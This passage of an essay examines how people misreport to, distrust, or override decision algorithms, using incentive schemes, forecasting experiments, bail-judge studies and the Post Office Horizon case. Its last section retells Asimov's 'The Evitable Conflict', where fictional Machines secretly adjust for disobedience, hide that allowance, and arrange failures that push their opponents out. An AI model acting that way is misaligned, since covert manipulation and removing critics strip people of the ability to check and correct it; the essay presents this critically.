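The protection against groups also assumes that each member cares only about the prediction for their own plant, so it doesn't cover bribes or orders from a boss. People may also care about many predictions at once. Dekel and colleagues give the example of an animal lover who scores web pages for a search engine and might give the carmaker's page an unfairly low score for the search "Jaguar", hoping to lift pages about the cat. For such cases, the paper proposes charging each person for the extra error their reports cause everyone else. With enough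 data, nobody is likely to gain more than a tiny amount by lying alone. Two people who cooperate may still gain, because each can lie in a way that lowers the other's charge.

### Paying people who agree with one another

Peer prediction pays for a report by comparing it with someone else's, which is useful when head office will never learn the truth. Suppose two supervisors separately inspect a machine, and each receives 10 roubles if their answers match. One machine in five is worn, and each supervisor judges correctly 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if one supervisor thinks the machine is worn, there is a 65% chance that the other does too. That supervisor can therefore expect 6.5 roubles on average for saying "worn" and 3.5 for saying "sound". A supervisor who thinks the machine is sound can expect 8.8 roubles for saying so and 1.2 for saying "worn". Each supervisor therefore expects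 to earn more by reporting honestly, provided they expect the other to do the same.

Honest answers match 82% of the time, which earns the supervisors 8.2 roubles on average. They can earn more if both always say "sound", because their answers then match every time and they get 10 roubles without looking at the machine.

Head office can remove that reward by subtracting the rate at which the two supervisors' answers match on different machines from the rate at which they match on the same machine. Supervisors who always say "sound" match equally often in both cases, so they earn nothing. Honest supervisors match 82% of the time on the same machine and about 62% on different ones, so they earn about 2 roubles. But if the two agree to call every odd-numbered machine worn, they earn 5 roubles, because they always match on the same machine and match only half the time on machines drawn at random.

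Even without collusion, paying people for agreement rewards them for reporting what their colleagues are likely to notice. A supervisor who has found a hidden crack may expect everyone else to call the machine sound, and would lose money by mentioning it. If a plant has only one reporting manager, there are no other reports to compare with that manager's.

### How honest are people when lying would pay?

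Experiments on cheap talk suggest that people are more honest than theory predicts when they could gain by lying. In *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011), participants played a manufacturer and its supplier. The manufacturer knows the demand forecast and sends a report to the supplier, who then decides how much capacity to build. The supplier pays for any unused capacity, so the manufacturer always wants more. In theory, the report should have no relation to the forecast and the supplier should ignore it.

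*Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"* (Leider, Keppler and colleagues, 2023) repeated the version of the original study that had found the smallest effect, with only eight participants. The replication used 46 participants at Cornell and 44 at Michigan, who played 30 rounds with a new anonymous partner each time. When the forecast rose by 100 units, the average report rose by 72 at Cornell and 75 at Michigan. Completely honest reports would have risen by 100, while the theory predicts no rise.

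The reports were still inflated. According to the fitted lines, when the forecast was 250, the average report was about 287 at Cornell and 276 at Michigan. Suppliers discounted the reports and built about 222 and 212 units, respectively. At the prices in the experiment, a supplier who knew the forecast would maximise expected profit by building 205, and one who ignored every report would always build about 159. So suppliers did fairly well by discounting these partly honest reports rather than ignoring them.

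People can also misreport when honesty is in their interest. *Aligning Capacity Decisions in Supply Chains When Demand Forecasts Are Private Information*, by Hyndman, Kraiselburd and Watson, reports an experiment in which two firms each received a private estimate of demand, exchanged messages and built capacity. Neither could sell more than the smaller of the two capacities, so both wanted their capacities to match. If the firms expect to coordinate well, exaggerating never helps and understating hurts. Yet in one version of the experiment, only 23.2% of messages were exactly honest. Larger misstatements were associated with lower profits for both firms, though small ones may have been profitable.

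Hyndman and colleagues suspected that participants were using a single number both to report their estimate and to signal what they planned to build, so they let 20 further participants send a separate recommendation about capacity. The average mismatch between the firms' capacities fell from 19.4 units to 8.4. The share of honest messages rose only to 28.5%, an increase that could be due to chance. For a capacity program, this suggests asking managers separately what they think the plant can make and what figure they want head office to use. Managers may still shade their estimate, but they have less need to use it to signal the figure they want.

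### What changes when the motive is distrust?

None of these experiments involved people who doubted a system's conclusions, so we can only reason about whether the schemes would work on them. Suppose a manager believes the plant can make 900 units, the program estimates 1,000, and the manager only wants the estimate to be right. Under the averaging rule in the first section, a single report of zero corrected the estimate overnight, while honest reports took weeks. If the program instead uses the median of several people's reports, zero and 900 have the same effect, so the manager no longer gains by exaggerating and needs no bonus to be honest.

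But the honest report may not change anything. If nine colleagues report 1,000, the median stays at 1,000 whatever the manager reports. A manager who is sure of being right might then run the plant slowly so that the colleagues report lower numbers too.

The Soviet bonus gives a lone doubter more say. With a tentative target of 1,000 and the rates above, a manager who promises 900 and makes 900 loses 40 from the tentative bonus, while one who promises 1,000 and makes 900 loses 60. A manager who expects to make 900 therefore does better by saying so. If the plant makes 1,000, the manager who promised 900 loses 20 and the one who promised 1,000 loses nothing. The manager doesn't have to trust the program's estimate, but does have to trust head office to pay as promised and not to use the answer to set a harsher target later, and someone who distrusts the system may well distrust the people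 who run it.

A bonus also has to be worth more to people than changing the conclusion. The participants in Treiman's experiments gave up too little money to show how large that bonus would have to be. Someone who wants to discredit the program altogether is even harder to persuade. That person doesn't prefer any particular figure, so using the median gives them no reason to be honest, and a bonus works only if they value it more than the damage they could do.

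Cheap talk works best when the manager is an honest doubter and head office knows it. If both sides want an accurate estimate, b is zero and the manager can report 900 exactly. But if head office mistakes the manager for someone who wants the estimate to be 100 too low, it will learn only whether capacity is above or below 700. Aryal and colleagues point out that their results depend only on the gap between the two sides, so they apply equally when the system is biased and the user is trying to protect themselves from it.

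## How can the system tell a correction from a manipulation?

Someone who honestly doubts the system may be unable to correct even an obvious error if head office mistakes them for a manipulator. Suppose one of a plant's five identical machines, each able to make 200 units a day, breaks beyond repair. The manager reports that capacity has fallen from 1,000 units a day to 800, but the program rejects the figure because the fall is so large. At another plant, all five machines work, but the manager sends the same report to get an easier target.

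The program receives the same number from both plants, so it can't tell the honest report from the false one by the number alone. Discounting reports for possible insincerity slows the program's response to both managers equally. A program that ignored every surprising report would stop the liar, but its estimate for the honest manager's plant would still include a broken machine.

### What each mistake costs

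Head office uses the estimate to decide how many units to promise customers. If it wrongly rejects a true report, it promises 1,000 units a day and delivers 800. At a penalty of £30 for each late unit, that costs £6,000 a day. If it wrongly accepts a false report, it turns away orders for 200 units that the plant could have made. At a profit of £10 a unit, that costs £2,000 a day. If p is the probability that the report is true, accepting it is cheaper when

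p × 6,000 > (1 − p) × 2,000, or p > 1/4

So head office should sometimes act on a report that is probably false. Suppose that each month one plant in 100 really loses a fifth of its capacity, and two managers in 100 falsely report such a loss. Only a third of these reports are true, but accepting them still costs less than rejecting them. But accepting them also makes lying more attractive. If more than three managers in 100 lie, fewer than a quarter of the reports will be true, and it will cost less to reject them all, including those from honest managers.

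Checking a report is often better than accepting or rejecting it outright. When a third of the reports are true, accepting one costs £1,333 a day on average and rejecting one costs £2,000. An inspection that settled the question could save £1,333 a day, or about £40,000 over 30 days. An engineer can examine a machine that the manager says is broken, whereas a crew can spoil a full-speed test by working slowly.

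Head office can also discover a wrong rejection more easily than a wrong acceptance. After a wrong rejection, the plant misses its deliveries within days, although a suspicious head office may blame the manager. After a wrong acceptance, the plant receives orders for 800 units and makes 800, so each day's figures seem to confirm the lie. Head office can limit this damage by accepting the lower figure provisionally and setting a date for an inspection.

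### When insincere ratings improve the system

Some users give insincere feedback to correct a system that has learned too little about other people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies this in programs that recommend books, videos or songs. These programs use other people's ratings to estimate what a person will like. They cannot learn every pattern in the ratings, so in the paper's model they keep the strongest ones and discard the rest.

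Suppose 100 readers like only a popular book and four like only a niche one. Each rates their favourite 1 and the other book 0. The strength of a pattern (its singular value) is here the square root of the number of readers, which is 10 for the popular book and 2 for the niche one. If the program discards patterns weaker than 3, it will discard the four readers' honest ratings and recommend the popular book to everyone.

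Now suppose 50 fans of the popular book give the niche book 0.8, although they have no interest in it. The two strongest patterns have strengths of about 10.9 and 4.1, so the program keeps both. It recommends the niche book to the four readers who want it and still recommends the popular book to everyone else. But if all 100 fans do this, liking one book almost always goes with liking the other. The second pattern's strength falls to about 1.6, so the program discards it and the effort fails.

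Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of collective rating gives some users better recommendations and nobody worse ones. They also simulated it with data from the book site Goodreads, using a language model trained to recommend young-adult books. The model initially recommended books by ten little-known authors to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had chosen them. The researchers then altered the training data as if fans of popular books had promoted these authors, and the figures rose to between 90% and 100%. Overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%.

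The simulation assumed that 80% of the readers of popular books would take part, far more than most campaigns could expect. It also had only 10 to 26 interested test readers for each author. But the motive is not rare. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw.

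This is the strongest case for letting users influence a system, because honest ratings had already failed and the false ones made the recommendations more accurate. A publisher with a network of fake accounts could use the same method to promote a bad book. The platform would have to find out whether people liked the books it recommended to them to tell the two campaigns apart.

### How often are people right when they overrule an algorithm?

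Bail judges in the United States often see a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence if released. They can overrule the computer's recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether overruling it improved decisions in one large mid-Atlantic city.

Simply comparing judges with the algorithm would mislead, because a defendant in jail can't miss court. But courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges released kinds of defendants whom strict judges detained. The researchers used the lenient judges' cases to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm, assuming that both released the same share of people.

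On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better. The sample was only 62 judges, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026), so that 10% is about six people.

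The successful judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for similar defendants. They also had similar politics and experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

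People can also catch a program's mistakes. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline where the software sometimes showed the wrong risk score because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites company case studies in which managers spotted and corrected poor statistical forecasts. But people can misjudge when to intervene. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research in which people relied too much on algorithms when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

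People sometimes override a system to look skilled, rather than to correct or damage it. In the economic model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), skilled workers disagree with an algorithm more often because they have better information of their own. Less skilled workers then overrule it too, so as to look skilled, even when it is more accurate than they are.

### Separating disagreement from observation

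People with no place to record an objection may express it by altering the data. According to *The Post Office Group Litigation, Advice on the Common Issues Judgment*, branch managers who sued the UK Post Office stated that Horizon, its branch accounting software, gave them no option to dispute an apparent shortfall, so they had to phone a helpline instead. They also stated that a branch could not start a new trading period until its manager had declared the accounts complete. The Post Office contested these statements. The High Court later found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects, so some of the managers had good reason to object.

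Head office could give plant managers a form with two boxes, one for what happened ("Machine 3 stopped on Tuesday and we made 800 units") and one for opinions ("I think the estimate of 1,000 is too high"). The program learns only from the first box, and a named person has to answer the second. A manager who wants to correct the estimate then doesn't have to falsely report zero output to get attention.

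If an objection automatically lowers the target, every manager will object, but if it does nothing, managers will go back to altering the output figures. Head office could instead respond by sending an engineer to inspect the machines. An honest manager with a broken machine would welcome the inspection, while a manager whose five machines all work would have little reason to ask for one. A hostile manager could still waste the engineers' time, so head office might charge managers who repeatedly make baseless objections.

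Giving people a separate place to record disagreement does not guarantee that they will report honestly. In Hyndman's capacity experiment, letting participants send a separate recommendation improved coordination but barely increased the share of honest messages. The experiment gave participants no reason to distrust a program, so it doesn't show whether an "I disagree" box would stop people who distrust one from falsifying data.

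### Judging overrides by their results

Since good and bad overrides look alike at the time, head office could log each one and compare it with what happened later. People whose overrides usually turn out to be right would gain more influence over the estimate.

This can take a long time. Suppose someone is right in 60% of their disagreements with the program. Head office would need about 150 disagreements to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this person from someone who guesses, at the usual 5% significance level. That may be practical for a busy judge, but a manager who objects once a month would need more than 12 years. If the person is right 80% of the time, fewer than 20 disagreements are enough.

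A plant manager can also make a false claim come true. Judges have much less control over whether a defendant turns up in court, but a manager who reports a capacity of 800 can then run the plant at 800 and earn a perfect score. Head office therefore has to score managers against something they don't control, such as an engineer's inspection. It could inspect a random sample of accepted reports, because inspecting only rejected ones would reveal little about liars.

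Keeping a log could also discourage people from correcting the program. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with judges using the recommendation as protection from blame. If a log makes it easy to blame people for mistaken overrides but never for following bad advice, they will stop objecting even when they are right. Head office should therefore score decisions to follow the program's advice as well as decisions to override it.

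### Explanations that a user can challenge

A manager can challenge a conclusion more precisely by challenging one of its premises. Suppose the program displays its calculation:

5 working machines × 200 units each = 1,000 units

If head office explains how it calculated the figure of 1,000, the manager can reply that only four machines work. An engineer can check that claim in a few minutes, whereas "1,000 is too high" includes nothing specific to check. But the explanation also shows a dishonest manager which fact to falsify. Head office can reduce this risk by explaining the calculation in terms of facts it can check itself, such as the number of machines.

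Showing people how a model works may not be enough to make them use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Some saw graphs of how the model used factors such as temperature and time of day. Among participants who had to choose between the model and their own predictions, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants could not challenge anything in the graphs, so the experiment did not test whether people can correct a model they can see.

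### Letting users adjust the answer

In the same experiment, some participants could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles. Of these, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to accept each prediction unchanged.

This replicated a result in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). In the paper's first experiment, 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, on a scale of 100. They knew the statistical model was wrong by 17.5 points on average. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it, but 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points.

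In a second experiment, even a little control made people more likely to choose the model. Of those who couldn't adjust its forecasts, 47% chose it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 5 or 10 points and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 2 points. People who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, people with limited control were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom, and limiting adjustments led to better forecasts in the long run.

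A learning system benefits if users can change its answer without changing its data. Head office could store the program's estimate, the manager's adjustment and the later result separately. A manager who thinks the estimate is wrong could then record an adjustment instead of filing a false report.

But Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people would use a model, not whether having control over it stopped them from feeding it false inputs. Greater acceptance can also hide an error. If the program estimates that a plant can make 1,000 units when it can make only 800, letting the manager adjust the estimate by 20 may make the manager feel better about the program while leaving most of the error in place. Small adjustments are useful for small disagreements, but if a machine is broken, someone needs to inspect it.

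### A system that allows for disobedience

A system could instead predict its users' resistance and compensate for it. Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), imagined this eleven years before "The Machine That Won the War". Four giant computers, the Machines, run the world's economy. Small problems appear, such as a canal in Mexico falling two months behind schedule and a Spanish mercury mine producing too little. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, wants to know why.

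Byerley first considers false data. An official named Hiram Mackenzie tells him that the Machines reject any figure inconsistent with their other data, such as an average July temperature of 57 °F in Iowa. Only an internally consistent set of false data could pass this check, and Mackenzie thinks this is almost impossible to produce. He is too confident, because a plant manager who supplies all the figures about the plant can do it with one false capacity figure.

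Byerley then suspects that people are receiving correct answers and ignoring them. Several of those involved in the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He plans to outlaw it, but the robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him this is pointless. The Machines treat each act of disobedience as data and adjust their next instruction so that further disobedience produces the intended result. They also arrange small failures that cost their opponents their positions. LitCharts' *I, Robot* summary describes the Machines as "quietly taking care of the only elements left that threaten them".

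A program can allow for disobedience by adjusting its recommendations. Suppose a manager always makes 10% less than the program recommends. If the target is 1,000 units, the program recommends 1,111, because 90% of 1,111 is about 1,000. Head office gets the output it wants without punishing anyone, and the manager can no longer discredit the program by ignoring its recommendations. This works well if the program's model of the plant is accurate and the manager's behaviour doesn't change.

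But the manager may have been making 10% less because a furnace overheats above 900 units. The program's correction would then push output back to 1,000 and damage the furnace, because it treated a limit of the plant as a fault in the manager. If a new manager follows instructions exactly, the plant will try to make 1,111 units. If the old manager discovers what the program is doing and starts to make 20% less, the program will raise the target to 1,250.

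The recommendation also stops being an estimate of what is best. Someone who reads "1,111" can't tell whether it is the plant's actual target or a figure raised because the manager is expected to make fewer. Head office could avoid this by showing both the target of 1,000 and the allowance for the manager's behaviour, so that the manager could dispute either one. In Asimov's story, the allowance must stay hidden, because people who knew about it would respond to it.

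Designers can account for users' reactions without secretly working against them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modelled how to design recommendations when a judge or doctor may be reluctant to depart from them. For example, a judge might detain a defendant mainly to avoid overruling a high-risk score. A designer who expects this might show a recommendation only when the program has strong evidence. This leaves the judge free to decide and could make it easier to disagree.

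The story's Machines make correction harder. Calvin accepts their control because she thinks they understand humanity's interests better than people do. If they were wrong about those interests, their opponents would be the most likely to notice, but the Machines remove their opponents from positions of influence. Nobody else could check, because the Machines' calculations have become too complex for people to follow. Users could still disobey, but that would no longer change the outcome.

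After a cave-in at the canal, officials put the original figures of the engineer in charge, Francisco Villafranca, through the Machine again and got a different answer from the one he had used. Villafranca insisted that he had faithfully followed the Machine's first answer. The regional official assumed that he was making excuses and noted that Villafranca belonged to the Society for Humanity. Villafranca was offered a lower post and resigned. If Calvin is right, he was probably telling the truth, and a record of the Machine's first answer could have proved it.
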